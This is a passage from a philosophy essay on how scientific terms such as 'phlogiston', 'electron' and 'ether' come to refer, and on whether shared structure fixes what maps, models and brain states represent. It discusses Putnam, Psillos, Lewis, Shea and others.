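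On the other hand, we can't require everything in the original description to be true. Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, points out that nothing in the world exactly fits the description of the electron that Niels Bohr and Ernest Rutherford gave in the early twentieth century. But particles with the right charge and mass do exist, and they are responsible for many of the effects that Bohr wanted to explain, such as the current in a wire. Putnam thinks we should take Bohr to have been referring to those particles.

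Putnam bases this on what he calls the principle of the benefit of the doubt. If a description fits nothing because the speakers had mistaken factual beliefs, we should assume that they would accept a reasonable reformulation, provided it is clear what the reformulation should be. Bohr evidently did, since he kept using the word "electron" without comment when he helped develop quantum mechanics. Putnam gives the same benefit to Gregor Mendel's "gene" and John Dalton's "atom", but not to "phlogiston", because he thinks that would be unreasonable charity.

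Putnam wanted the principle partly to block the sceptical argument that if no scientific term from more than fifty years ago referred to anything, we should expect that none of ours does either. But that motive doesn't tell us which reformulations are reasonable, and Hao complains that Putnam never says. After all, "burning things absorb phlogiston instead of releasing it" is also a reformulation. We can't say that the reasonable ones belong to theories that worked, because, as Larry Laudan pointed out, phlogiston theory made successful predictions too.

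### Psillos's formula

Stathis Psillos offered a sharper condition in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012). For a theoretical term *t* and a thing *x*:

*t* refers to *x* if and only if *x* causes phenomena φ and D(*x*)

Here φ stands for the phenomena that scientists introduced the term to explain, and D is a description of how *x* is supposed to cause them. This view is a form of causal descriptivism. For "phlogiston", φ is burning, and D includes the claim that burning things contain *x* and give it off. Oxygen helps to cause burning, but it doesn't satisfy D. Nothing both causes burning and satisfies D, so the word refers to nothing, which is the result we wanted.

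Psillos recognised that it is difficult to decide how much to put into D. If D specifies only that the thing plays some part in burning, oxygen satisfies it and "phlogiston" refers again. But if D includes everything that scientists confidently believed, almost no old term will refer. Early researchers were sure, for example, that an electron always has a definite position and momentum, but quantum mechanics implies that it doesn't. Hao adds that even the claim that electrons have a fixed mass and charge has become controversial in relativistic quantum field theory.

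Psillos replied that scientists generally take care to attach enough description to a term to pick out its referent, but not so much that the term would stop referring when the theory changes. The electron fits this reply poorly, because physicists had no reason to leave definite positions out of their description when nobody suspected that electrons might lack them.

### Building the experiment into the description

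Hao keeps Psillos's formula but divides D into two parts. One part lists causal properties scientists attribute to the thing. The other describes the experiments in which the thing appears to have those properties, including how to build the apparatus and the conditions under which it works. Hao argues that such a description can remain exactly true even when scientists abandon the theory behind it.

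Joseph Priestley's work in 1774 is one of Hao's main examples. Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected the gas it released. A candle burned in the gas with a remarkably strong flame, and he judged it "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air". On his theory, burning things release phlogiston into the air, so air that has lost its phlogiston can absorb more and support a better flame.

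Priestley called the gas in his jar "dephlogisticated air", meaning air that has lost its phlogiston. Phlogiston does not exist, so nothing fits that description, but the gas was oxygen. According to Hao, the description that matters is something like "the gas that comes off when you heat this powder in this way, and in which candles burn better than in ordinary air". Oxygen satisfies that description, and a chemist today can obtain it by following Priestley's instructions. Philip Kitcher had suggested that Priestley sometimes used the phrase "dephlogisticated air" for the gas he had collected, and so referred to oxygen, and sometimes for whatever fitted the theory, and so referred to nothing. Hao accepts much of this and supports it with a variation on Donnellan's martini example. The chairman of a teetotallers' union asks an informant to bring him the man drinking a martini, and the informant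 brings a man at random and makes up a story about him. If the chairman later says that he should fine "the man drinking a martini", he refers to the man he met, although the description is false. On Hao's account, Priestley referred to the gas in his jar in the same way.

Hao treats the electron's position in a similar way. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the spread in a particle's position, Δ*x*, and the spread in its momentum, Δ*p*, are related by

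Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Suppose that a cloud chamber, in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets, locates an electron to within a tenth of a millimetre. The electron's momentum must then be uncertain by at least 5 × 10⁻³¹ kilogram-metres per second. But an electron travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has a momentum about fifty million times larger than that. So in this chamber we can describe the electron as having a definite position and momentum, and the error will be far too small for the chamber to reveal.

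The physicists who built the early chambers did not know about this limit, so they could not have written it into their description. Hao answers that they didn't need to, because they knew how to build the chamber. This is the main difference between Hao's view and Rivat's. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) ties a description to the range of conditions over which the theory behind it is accurate. Hao objects that Rivat's approach would not help Priestley, whose explanation of why candles burned so well in his gas was not accurate under any conditions.

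Only the person who fixes the reference has to know all this. Later speakers borrow the word as they would a name. The word can refer to electrons everywhere, even if all the first cloud chambers were in the northern hemisphere.

One might worry that this makes reference too easy again. Something appears to leave a burning log, so why doesn't "phlogiston" refer to it? Hao answers that an electron in a cloud chamber not only appears to have a definite position but has one according to a correct, less detailed theory that leaves out negligible effects. No such theory of burning includes phlogiston. This is a good answer, but it means the "exactly true" description has a margin of error, whose size the apparatus determines.

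The choice of what to include in D remains a problem. Hao leaves Priestley's false explanation of the flame out of the description of "dephlogisticated air", but keeps the false claim that burning things release phlogiston in the description of "phlogiston". The difference seems to be that Priestley had a sample of the gas and could pick it out without his theory. But in the 1780s Priestley came to think that phlogiston was "inflammable air", the gas we call hydrogen, and he had jars of that too. Hao's account seems to imply that he referred to hydrogen when he pointed to one of these jars and said "phlogiston". I don't think this refutes the account, but it suggests that "phlogiston" sometimes referred.

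### Whether any core has to be true

Hoefer and Martí reject this view in *Realism, Reference & Perspective*. They argue that if reference requires any core of D to be true, Kripke's objections to descriptivism return, because scientists can be ignorant of the core or wrong about it. Physicists long held that neutrinos have no mass, and treated this as central to what a neutrino is. In 1998 they learned that neutrinos do have mass, and nobody concluded that earlier physicists had failed to refer to neutrinos.

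Hoefer and Martí also imagine that J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, believed that electrons vary in mass and charge and are not parts of atoms. In this story, his only true beliefs about them are that they are negatively charged and that they make up cathode rays, the beams inside certain glass tubes. But those tubes also contained negative ions, which are charged atoms or molecules, so his true beliefs don't single out electrons. Hoefer and Martí think he would still be referring to electrons.

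Hao's account can deal with much of this. Hoefer and Martí stipulate that their Thomson has most of the real Thomson's experimental knowledge, so he could describe electrons as the particles whose paths a magnet of a given strength bends by a given amount in a given tube. This description excludes ions, because even the lightest ion is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron and the magnet would bend its path much less. D can also leave out the claim that neutrinos have no mass, since the experiments that detected them did not depend on it.

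Hoefer and Martí add that Wolfgang Pauli introduced neutrinos to carry energy that seemed to go missing in a type of radioactive decay, not as the cause of an observed phenomenon. Hao doubts that this case is so different, since physicists had already studied the decay in experiments, but accepts that some terms begin as pure theory. Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, and experiments supported his proposal in 1969. On Hao's account, "quark" at first meant whatever fitted Gell-Mann's description, and the experiments later fixed its reference to the particles themselves.

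In place of a core description, Hoefer and Martí propose that naming is a process. A community gradually acquires "epistemic handles" on a thing, such as ways to detect, produce or measure it, and the word's reference settles as these accumulate. Someone could describe the handles, but Hoefer and Martí think the descriptions play no part in fixing the reference. Chemists seemed to have handles on phlogiston, but these failed as experiments improved, so the word never acquired a settled use.

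This fits the history of science well, but it doesn't entirely remove the need for a description. When chemists thought they were working with phlogiston, they were using real procedures on real substances. The natural explanation for why "phlogiston" didn't come to refer to one of those substances is that none of them fit the description of what phlogiston was supposed to do.

In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki keep the core description but let later scientists supply it. Antoine Lavoisier, who named oxygen, falsely believed that it was the source of all acids; hydrochloric acid contains none. If this belief was part of his core description, as Iikawa and Sasaki think, Psillos's original theory implies that his word "oxygen" did not refer. On their theory, the word refers to whatever satisfies the core description in later chemistry. Lavoisier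 and the later chemists must still share some descriptions, for example that a particular experiment produces the gas, and the later core description must explain why the gas fits these shared descriptions.

On Iikawa and Sasaki's theory, what people refer to can depend on what happens after they die. Eighteenth-century chemists identified gold by the fact that only a certain mixture of acids dissolves it, which is also true of platinum. If their successors had decided to call both metals "gold", the earlier chemists would have been referring to both. Iikawa and Sasaki accept this, but it is hard to see why Priestley's reference to the gas in his jar should have depended on anyone's later decision. Hao also objects that their theory doesn't tie a term to the phenomena that gave scientists a reason to believe in the thing. And even on their theory, at least one of Lavoisier's beliefs has to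 be true, although it need not be the one he thought most important.

### Fresnel's ether

In the examples so far, scientists were right about some of a thing's properties and wrong about others. The luminiferous ether is a purer test of whether structure matters, because physicists kept the equations after abandoning the ether they were supposed to describe.

In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that was supposed to fill all space. He worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Let *i* be the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. The reflected wave's amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming wave's and ignoring its sign, is

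sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

for light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the two beams, and

tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*)

for light that vibrates within that plane. If light strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, *r* is about 28 degrees, and the fractions are 0.30 and 0.09. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the first sort of light and less than 1 per cent of the second.

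Physicists still use Fresnel's equations. Fresnel thought the amplitudes in them measured motion in the ether, but physicists now take them to measure the strength of an electric field, which needs no medium. If we pair each of Fresnel's ether vibrations with the electric field in the same beam of light, the relations he described hold exactly between the fields, so his theory is structurally accurate about those relations.

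John Worrall used this case in 1989 to defend structural realism, the view that successful theories correctly describe the world's structure even when they are wrong about what has that structure. Cao (2014), in *Complete, but Real. A Constructivist Account of Reference*, distinguishes two versions. On Worrall's version, which goes back to Henri Poincaré, we can know the relations but not the things that stand in them. Steven French and James Ladyman defend the other version, on which structure is all there is.

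Neither version gives much importance to whether "ether" referred. According to Cao, Worrall denies that a theory's terms refer one by one and thinks that only the theory as a whole corresponds to anything. In *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011), Ladyman argues that phlogiston theory got some of the world's causal structure right and that we can regard some of its central terms as referring. But he concludes that reference is not the key to deciding what kind of realism to accept.

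Causal descriptivists have to say whether "ether" referred, and their answer depends on what they include in the core description. In 1999 Psillos took the core description of the ether to be that it is the medium through which light travels. He thought the electromagnetic field satisfies this description, so he concluded that "ether" referred to the field. But nineteenth-century physicists also expected the earth's motion through the ether to produce an "ether wind", and nothing in relativity theory corresponds to that. If the core description includes the claims behind that expectation, "ether" referred to nothing. Putnam denies that we can find a referent for "ether" in relativity theory, and Rivat lists it among the terms that appear not to refer.

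Both sides agree that Fresnel's equations were right and that there is no elastic medium, so they hardly disagree about how accurate he was. Stanford (2003) complains that some defences of past theories concede the very points that were in dispute, and the claim that "ether" refers to the electromagnetic field could be one of them. If the word refers to the field only because the field carries light, then the fact that it refers is little evidence of how well Fresnel understood what he was referring to.

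As with the pendulum and the electric circuit, a shared structure doesn't establish reference by itself. Certain waves that cross from one block of elastic solid into another obey an equation of the same form as Fresnel's, but nobody thinks he was referring to them. The electric field is a better candidate because it was present in the beams of light he studied. Cao thinks that enough structural description can fix a referent for practical purposes, but gives an example of how description can fall short. In the late 1960s a single description fitted both quarks and gluons, and physicists called both "partons" until they found differences between them.

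### How near is near enough?

David Lewis proposed in the early 1970s that a theory can define all its new terms at once. He imagined a detective who explains a murder with a story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. If exactly one trio of people did everything in the story, then X, Y and Z are those people. In general, we replace a theory's new terms with variables and look for the one set of things that makes the result true.

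A detective who has the right three people may still get the day of a meeting wrong, and it would be absurd to conclude that he had accused nobody. Lewis therefore allowed that if nothing satisfies a theory perfectly, its terms can refer to whatever comes nearest, provided it comes near enough. This gives Bohr's "electron" a referent without requiring any particular belief of his to be true, but it leaves open how to measure nearness.

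We can't measure a theory's accuracy by counting its true claims, because the count depends on how the theory is stated. Suppose that phlogiston theory consists of four claims: phlogiston takes part in burning, it takes part in the rusting of metals, it takes part in breathing, and it passes into the air in all three processes. Oxygen fits three of the four. Now state the same theory differently: phlogiston takes part in all three processes, it passes into the air in burning, it does so in rusting, and it does so in breathing. Oxygen fits only one of these four claims, although the two lists are logically equivalent.

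We could give more weight to the important claims, but we would have to say which ones are important. Papineau (1996) raises this problem for any view on which theories define their terms, asking which assumptions contribute to the definition. As Hoefer and Martí describe his approach, some assumptions definitely belong in the definition, some definitely don't, and others may or may not. This vagueness is often harmless, because the same thing fits the definite assumptions whether or not we add the doubtful ones. But with "ether" we have to decide whether to include the doubtful ones, and some philosophers conclude that such questions have no determinate answer.

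In particular cases, we can measure nearness less arbitrarily, for example by comparing an error with what the relevant experiments could detect. The error in treating an electron as having a definite position was far too small for a cloud chamber to reveal. The claim that metals lose something when they turn to rust or ash was a much larger error, since chemists could weigh the metal and find that it had gained weight. This comparison gives the right verdicts on both terms, and it doesn't depend on how anyone words the theory. But it works best for quantities, and we can't use it to decide whether being an elastic medium was essential to being the ether.

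It also helps to ask whether one candidate fits the description clearly better than the others. Nothing besides the electron comes close to fitting Bohr's description. Phlogiston has several partial matches. Oxygen takes part in the right processes but moves in the wrong direction, and Hasok Chang has argued that if chemists had kept the word, it might have come to refer to chemical potential energy or to free electrons. The lack of a clearly best match could explain why "phlogiston" failed to refer, without any exact threshold for fit. But a candidate can fit clearly better than the others and still fit poorly, so we would still need some minimum, and we can't determine it from the experiments or from comparing candidates.

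## The view that representation requires shared structure

Maps and mental images contain no descriptions that could be true or false of a thing, so a core description can't determine what they are about. Some philosophers argue that shared structure determines this instead. They point out that a map is useful because the relations among its marks match the relations among places, and argue that many brain states represent the world in the same way.

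### Structure that guides action

Defenders of this view differ over how close the match must be. Cummins requires an isomorphism, while Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie ask only that the physical relations among a representation's parts preserve some of the relations among the parts of what it represents.

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) retells Cummins's example of a small driverless car. Inside the car, a pin runs along a slot cut into a card, and the bends in the slot steer the wheels. As the car rolls forward, cogs on the rear axle pull the card along. If the bends in the slot match the bends in a maze, the car gets through without touching the sides. With a different card, it crashes. The car can't detect where it is in the maze, so it has to start at the right point and track how far it has gone, which works only if distances along the card match distances along the maze.

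Shea's main biological example is the rat. Place cells, which are neurons in a part of the brain called the hippocampus, each fire when the rat is in a particular area. Together they carry accurate information about where the rat is, but a set of separate detectors could do the same, and the cells' arrangement in the brain does not match the arrangement of the places. The reason to think the rat has a map is that cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, even when the rat is resting or asleep. Before the rat sets off, its cells often fire in a sequence that corresponds to the route it is about to take towards food.

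Suppose, as Shea does, that the rat's brain runs through several such sequences and picks the shortest. If one route to the food sets off a chain of five cells and another a chain of nine, the rat takes the first. This is a good way to choose a route only if cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together. So the match between the relations among cells and the relations among places helps explain why the rat gets to the food quickly.

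Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, call structural similarity the "fuel of success". They mean that it causes success in the ordinary experimental sense, so changing how similar an animal's map is to the terrain would change how well the animal does.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, state three conditions under which a structural representation explains what a system does:

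- The system undertakes some task, such as getting to a particular place.
- The outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task.
- Success depends on the degree of that resemblance.

Some critics accept all this and still deny that the component represents anything. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto argue that a similarity can cause success without being *about* anything, just as we can truthfully compare two objects when neither represents the other. Lee and Calder reply that we explain how tourists get around London by calling their Underground map accurate, and that we do so because the tourists' success depends on how well the map corresponds to the network. If the rat's success depends on its place cells in the same way, we have the same reason to call them accurate or inaccurate.

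Lee and Calder offer their account as a sufficient condition for representing, and allow that other things may represent without sharing structure. The necessity claim rules this out because it makes structural accuracy necessary for reference.

### If only accurate models represent

In 2003 Mauricio Suárez objected that structural theories leave no room for misrepresentation. If a model has to match a thing to represent it, then a model that doesn't match can't represent the thing even inaccurately. Yet nearly every scientific model is inaccurate in some way.

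Andreas Bartels tried to answer this objection in 2006. On his account, a model's potential targets are all the systems whose structure it preserves. A "representational mechanism", which may be a scientist's intention or a causal connection, determines the actual target. The model represents the actual target correctly if it is one of the potential targets, and misrepresents it otherwise.

Pero and Suárez (2015), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, reply that structure then has no part in determining what the model represents. Suppose that a model preserves the structure of two systems, A1 and A2, but not of A3 or A4. If a scientist selects A3 as the target, the model misrepresents A3 but doesn't represent A4 at all. Since the model matches neither, only the scientist's choice can explain the difference. Comparing structures also can't reveal every error about which system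 a model is for. If the scientist built the model for A1 and a colleague mistakenly applies it to A2, the comparison won't show the mistake, because the model matches both.

Bartels's treatment of misrepresentation seems right and is close to Cummins's distinction between target and content. But he also wrote that a model represents something only if it preserves that thing's structure, which contradicts his claim that a model can misrepresent A3. He can consistently say that a model must match a thing's structure to represent it correctly, but that is a claim about accuracy.

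### The billiard-ball model of gases

Others have tried to save the necessity claim by weakening the match it requires, so that an inaccurate model can still meet the requirement. Pero and Suárez test this idea on a well-known model of gases. The physicist Norman Campbell compared a gas to a box of tiny, perfectly elastic balls, and the philosopher Mary Hesse later made them billiard balls. The model is inaccurate in three ways:

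- *Abstraction* means leaving out a feature that the target has. A gas released into an empty space spreads out and doesn't go back, but nothing in the collisions of billiard balls corresponds to this.
- *Pretence* means giving the target a feature that it lacks. Billiard balls are hard and shiny, and gas molecules are neither.
- *Simulation* means doing both to the same items. In the model, a gas's viscosity (its resistance to flowing) depends on the size and shape of the container. In a real gas, it depends on the condition of the gas itself, such as its temperature.

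To define these formally, Pero and Suárez pair each item *a* in the target with an item *f*(*a*) in the model. (With the map of four towns, the pairing ran the other way, from the marks to the towns.) Let R be a property or relation in the target, and R′ the corresponding one in the model. Then the model abstracts if, for some *a*,

R(*a*) but not R′(*f*(*a*))

and it pretends if, for some *a*,

R′(*f*(*a*)) but not R(*a*).

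It simulates if it abstracts one relation and pretends another for the same items.

There are also two ways for a mapping to preserve structure. It is *complete* if everything that holds in the target also holds in the model, and *faithful* if everything that holds in the model also holds in the target:

- complete: if R(*a*), then R′(*f*(*a*))
- faithful: if R′(*f*(*a*)), then R(*a*)

A complete mapping therefore rules out abstraction, and a faithful one rules out pretence.

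In mathematics, a homomorphism usually must be complete but need not be faithful. Bartels used the word for a mapping that is both and that gives every item in the model a counterpart in the target. Pero and Suárez call such a mapping an epimorphism. An isomorphism must also pair the items one to one.

Bartels suggested relaxing the demand for faithfulness. If one ball stands for several molecules, it would be enough for each of the ball's properties to belong to at least one of them. A fast ball could then stand for both a fast molecule and a slow one, and the model would represent the slow molecule as fast. This change makes no difference in an isomorphism, because each ball stands for only one molecule.

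| Mapping | Allows abstraction | Allows pretence | Allows simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphism (complete only) | no | yes | no |
| Epimorphism | no | no | no |
| Epimorphism with relaxed faithfulness | no | yes | no |
| Isomorphism | no | no | no |
| Isomorphism with relaxed faithfulness | no | no | no |

(The summary table that Pero and Suárez print has a "yes" for abstraction in the last row, but their own argument rules this out, so it is probably a misprint.)

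None of these mappings allows abstraction, and Pero and Suárez think that most if not all scientific models abstract. Bartels was also willing to relax completeness and require a model to preserve only some relations among some items. But he set no lower limit and accepted that, in an extreme case, the model would have no content left. If a model can meet a requirement without preserving any structure, the requirement doesn't show that structure is necessary.

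The test may be unfair in counting omissions as errors. By these definitions, a street map that doesn't show height is incomplete as soon as one street is higher than another. A structuralist could answer that we should compare the map with a description of the city that leaves out height. This seems reasonable, since Pero and Suárez accept that a real system has a definite structure only under some description. But if we can always leave out whatever the model omits, no model can ever be incomplete. Something other than structure must determine which features the model is supposed to capture.

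### What remains of the necessity claim

Structuralists can also say that similarity comes in degrees. According to Lee and Calder, a correspondence need only be as strong as the task requires. This allows for small errors, but larger errors are still a problem. If a rat's map is so bad that the rat gets lost, the correspondence was too weak for the task. Lee and Calder call such a map inaccurate, which implies that it still represents the rat's surroundings. So the required degree of similarity is a condition for succeeding at the task, and a representation can fail to meet it.

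Shea proposes a different minimum. A correspondence gives a state its content by explaining how evolution or learning led the animal to behave as it does, so it must have held at least roughly on the past occasions when the behaviour benefited the animal. It need not hold today or have held most of the time. For example, prey animals often run from noises when no predator is near. Their alarm can still be about predators, because the few occasions when a predator was there explain why the animals run.

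On Shea's account, an animal can't have a structural representation of the layout of its surroundings unless something inside it has at some point corresponded, at least roughly, to that layout. But this requirement applies to the history of a whole system of representations, and any one of them can be badly wrong. Shea also thinks a state can represent something without sharing its structure, just by correlating with it, if the system makes use of the correlation.

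The remaining reply to Suárez's objection is that something other than structure fixes the target. Lee and Calder give the example of a rat that has learned one maze and is now in another. The target of its map is the new maze, because the rat is using the map to get through it. The content is the old maze, and the map is accurate to the extent that the two mazes are alike. This answers the objection completely, but it gives up the claim that shared structure is necessary for reference, since the rat would still be using its map for the new maze even if the two mazes had nothing in common.

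A representation may still need some structure to be right or wrong about its target's structure. A single dot can stand for four towns, but it can't present them in any order, right or wrong, because that takes a layout. This requirement is weaker than shared structure, since it doesn't imply that the representation's structure must match its target's.

### Newman's objection

Suárez pointed out a difficulty with the idea that matching structure is sufficient for reference, even if it isn't necessary. Matching works in both directions, so if a map has the same structure as a town, the town has the same structure as the map, but the town doesn't represent the map.

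A more serious difficulty is that matches are too easy to find. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that all we can know about the physical world beyond our perceptions is its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied the next year that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Any collection with enough members has relations among them with whatever structure we choose. If we know only that *some* relations in the world have a certain structure, we therefore know no more than how many things there are.

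Shea shows how to construct such a relation, using a group of macaques. Suppose three monkeys, Ada, Bo and Cy, are in that order of dominance, and I have a penny, a button and a key in my pocket. I pair the penny with Ada, the button with Bo and the key with Cy, and say that one object "outranks" another when its monkey dominates the other's. The penny then outranks the button, and the button outranks the key, so the objects in my pocket have exactly the same structure as the monkeys' hierarchy. The same would be true of any three objects under any pairing. As Shea says, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded to the towns and rivers of India in this way before anyone had surveyed India.

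The philosopher Alistair Isaac calls it "misguided" to worry that an isomorphism preserves only the number of things, because the worry relies on a narrow notion from set theory. Isaac has a point. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, describes a music class in which children sit in a circle with their parents. If we pair each child with his or her own parent, we can ask whether the children are in the same order as the parents. The answer could easily be no, because we have chosen both the relation and the pairing. If it is yes, we can find out who is sitting to the left of a parent by looking at the children. So a structural correspondence can be a substantial fact, but only once we have specified the relations and the pairing, which was Millikan's point against Cummins.

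### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem for words in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He argued that even if we knew the truth value of every sentence in a language, we could not work out what its words refer to.

A world with three animals is enough to show how the argument works. Tom is a cat, Rex is a dog and Bess is a horse. Bess is the biggest and Tom is the smallest. Now reinterpret the language by replacing Tom with Rex, Rex with Bess, and Bess with Tom throughout:

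| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Bess |
| "Bess" | Bess | Tom |
| "is a cat" | true of Tom | true of Rex |
| "is bigger than" | Bess to Rex, Bess to Tom, Rex to Tom | Tom to Bess, Tom to Rex, Bess to Rex |

"Tom is a cat" is true on the ordinary interpretation. It is still true on the permuted one, because "Tom" now refers to Rex and "is a cat" is true of Rex. "Bess is bigger than Tom" is also still true, because it now relates Tom to Rex, and that pair is on the new list. "Tom is bigger than Rex" is still false, because it now relates Rex to Bess, and that pair is not on the list.

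Every other sentence we can build from these words also keeps its truth value. A predicate is true of an animal on the ordinary interpretation exactly when it is true of that animal's replacement on the permuted one, so each simple sentence keeps its truth value. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to, and "some" and "every" still cover the same three animals. For example, "Something is bigger than everything else" is still true, but because of Tom rather than Bess.

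Putnam showed that some such reinterpretations preserve the truth value of every sentence in every possible situation, not just the actual one. All of a speaker's beliefs could therefore be true, and have all their internal structure, without determining that "Tom" refers to Tom.

An obvious answer is that "Tom" refers to Tom because people gave that name to the cat. Putnam replied that this causal theory only adds more sentences, whose words ("cause", "refer") we can reinterpret like any others. David Lewis objected that, according to the theory, the causal connection itself fixes reference, whether or not we accept a sentence about it. It therefore doesn't matter that the sentence has other interpretations.

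### Lewis's preference for natural properties

Lewis had his own reason to worry about Putnam's argument. His method of defining a theory's new terms works only if the theory's other words keep their usual meanings. If we treated every word as new, we could make the theory true in a vast number of ways.

In the early 1980s, Lewis proposed that some properties and relations are more *natural* than others. Mass and electric charge are highly natural, because things that share them are really alike. Being either a cat or a cherry is much less natural. On Lewis's view, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best combines making speakers' beliefs come out true with giving their words natural referents. This rules out many of Putnam's interpretations. "Bigger than" ordinarily orders things by size, but on the permuted interpretation it puts a cat above a horse and a horse above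 a dog, an order that matches no obvious physical quantity.

The proposal also helps with Newman's objection, since the relation I defined among the objects in my pocket is not natural. But when two systems share a natural structure, as the pendulum and the electric circuit do, the proposal doesn't determine which one is represented. It also doesn't determine which labels are correct when a structure is symmetrical. If three towns lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, a map that shows only the distances between them fits equally well under all six ways of labelling its dots.

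Shea thinks that requiring natural relations would also exclude too much, and that the requirement would need a principled reason. Lewis thought the world imposes this requirement whether or not speakers intend it. But it is hard to see why a word should refer to the more natural of two candidates if nothing about how people use the word favours that candidate.

### Correspondences that a system uses

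Shea's own solution is to count only the correspondences that a system exploits. A correspondence between a relation among internal states and a relation among things in the world has to meet three conditions:

- Later processing in the system responds in a systematic way to the relation among the internal states.
- The things in the world, and the relation among them, matter to the tasks that the system performs.
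- The correspondence directly explains how the system performs those tasks.

Shea uses "tasks" to mean outcomes that a system can bring about from a range of starting points and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced.

Vervet monkeys show why the first condition matters. They have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that mirrors the predators' relative heights. But a vervet that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the other two. The monkeys use the correlation between each call and a predator, but they don't use the correspondence with height.

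The second and third conditions limit what the rat's place cells can represent. Suppose the connections between the cells matched differences in light across the arena even better than they matched distances. Shea would still say that they represent distances, because the rat gets to its food by covering distances, and light could help only by being correlated with them. We can test such a claim by asking how much the rat's success would change if each correspondence became more or less accurate. The feature whose correspondence makes the biggest difference is a good candidate for what the cells represent.

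This removes most of the unwanted matches without appealing to naturalness in general. But because it relies on causes, tasks and history, it doesn't establish the sufficiency claim. Shea calls structural correspondence a necessary part of a sufficient condition for content. In the rat, most place cells stand for their places because their activity correlates with the rat's being there and the rat uses that correlation, not because of structure. The connections between cells then represent how near those places are to each other.

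Structure can still settle what some elements stand for once others have a fixed referent. If a map has a labelled dot for London and several unlabelled ones, we can tell from their positions which places the unlabelled dots stand for. Shea imagines adding a new place cell to a rat's hippocampus and connecting it to the existing cells but not to the senses. It would stand for a place because of its connections alone. There would be less room for those connections to be wrong, since with different connections the cell would presumably stand for a different place. A cell that correlates with a place, by contrast, can be wrongly connected and still stand for that place.

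Even on Shea's account, some indeterminacy remains. Many slightly different scales could convert the timing of the cells' activity into distances, and several may explain the rat's success equally well. Shea accepts that the content is then indeterminate between them.

### Whether structural representations are a distinct kind

Many structuralists also hope to distinguish real representations from mere detectors. The metal strip in a thermostat reliably lengthens as the room warms, but few philosophers want to say it represents temperature the way a map represents a city. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that shared structure can't mark this difference because the strip has it too, with greater lengths corresponding to higher temperatures.

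Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had argued that the thermostat doesn't *use* the resemblance between the strip's lengths and the room's temperatures. We could scramble the lengths, so that the strip was longest at a middling temperature, and the thermostat would still work provided that each length led to the right response. Facchin replies that we can't scramble the order in time. If the room goes from 18 degrees to 20 and then to 22, while the strip goes through its states for 18, 22 and 20, the heating will switch on or off at the wrong moment. So every working detector depends at least on its states occurring in the same order as the conditions it detects. Facchin concludes that structural representations are no more like maps than detectors are.

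This argument works only if a system can use a resemblance without responding to the relations involved. Nothing in the thermostat compares one state of the strip with the next. The states come in the right order only because each one is right when it occurs, so the correlation between length and temperature is enough to explain everything the thermostat does. On Shea's stricter account, the rat exploits a structural correspondence, unlike the thermostat.

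In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga agrees that stricter definitions exclude simple detectors, but doubts that they pick out what structuralists want. Some crickets have a cell that fires rapidly when it detects a bat's ultrasound. Suppose it fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off. If an injection made that 100 times faster, the cricket would escape from bats just as well, so it isn't using the relation between the two states. But a bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar does rely on a relation. The link between two states in its brain corresponds to a link between yellow and nectar in the world. If someone painted all the flowers in a garden pink, bees that learned to associate pink with nectar would do badly once the paint was gone. The stricter definitions therefore include this simple kind of learning, which is very different from reading a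 map.

If we also require, as Shea does, that some further mechanism respond to the relation, simple associations like the bee's probably no longer qualify. But cells for yellowness and roundness that fire in synchrony still would. According to one hypothesis, this is how the brain registers that the two properties belong to the same object. Requiring more varied operations on the internal states excludes that example too, but insects that find food by comparing what they see with a stored snapshot still qualify. Artiga suspects that the added requirements, not the shared structure, explain why the remaining cases seem like representations.

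Lee and Calder answer that detectors and maps may differ only in degree, and that a useful concept can have borderline cases. They are also willing to accept that some complex detectors represent. This dispute is mainly about which things are representations, and it makes less difference to what those representations are about. If a thermostat's strip is about anything, it is about the temperature of its room, because someone installed it there.

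## Perceiving an object while getting its features wrong

A speaker who knows almost nothing about a person can still refer to them by name, because a public practice connects the name to its bearer. Perception doesn't rely on such a practice, so when someone looks at a thing and thinks "that is yellow", the connection between perceiver and thing has to determine what the thought is about. We can therefore use perception to test the causal, descriptive and structural views without relying on how other speakers use a word.

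In a kind of case that goes back to Paul Grice (1961), Sally looks straight ahead and seems to see a yellow cube. A disguised mirror stands in front of her at 45 degrees, reflecting a white cube off to one side that looks yellow because of the lighting. Another cube, which really is yellow, is hidden directly behind the mirror. Openshaw and Weksler, in *A puzzle about seeing for representationalism*, accept Grice's conclusion that Sally sees the white cube, and cite experiments in which non-philosophers drew the same conclusion.

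Sally is wrong about the white cube's colour and location. Her experience fits the hidden cube perfectly, so if fit determined what she was seeing, she would be seeing the hidden cube and making no mistake. Comparing structures gives the same wrong result, since the layout she seems to see matches the one that includes the hidden cube.

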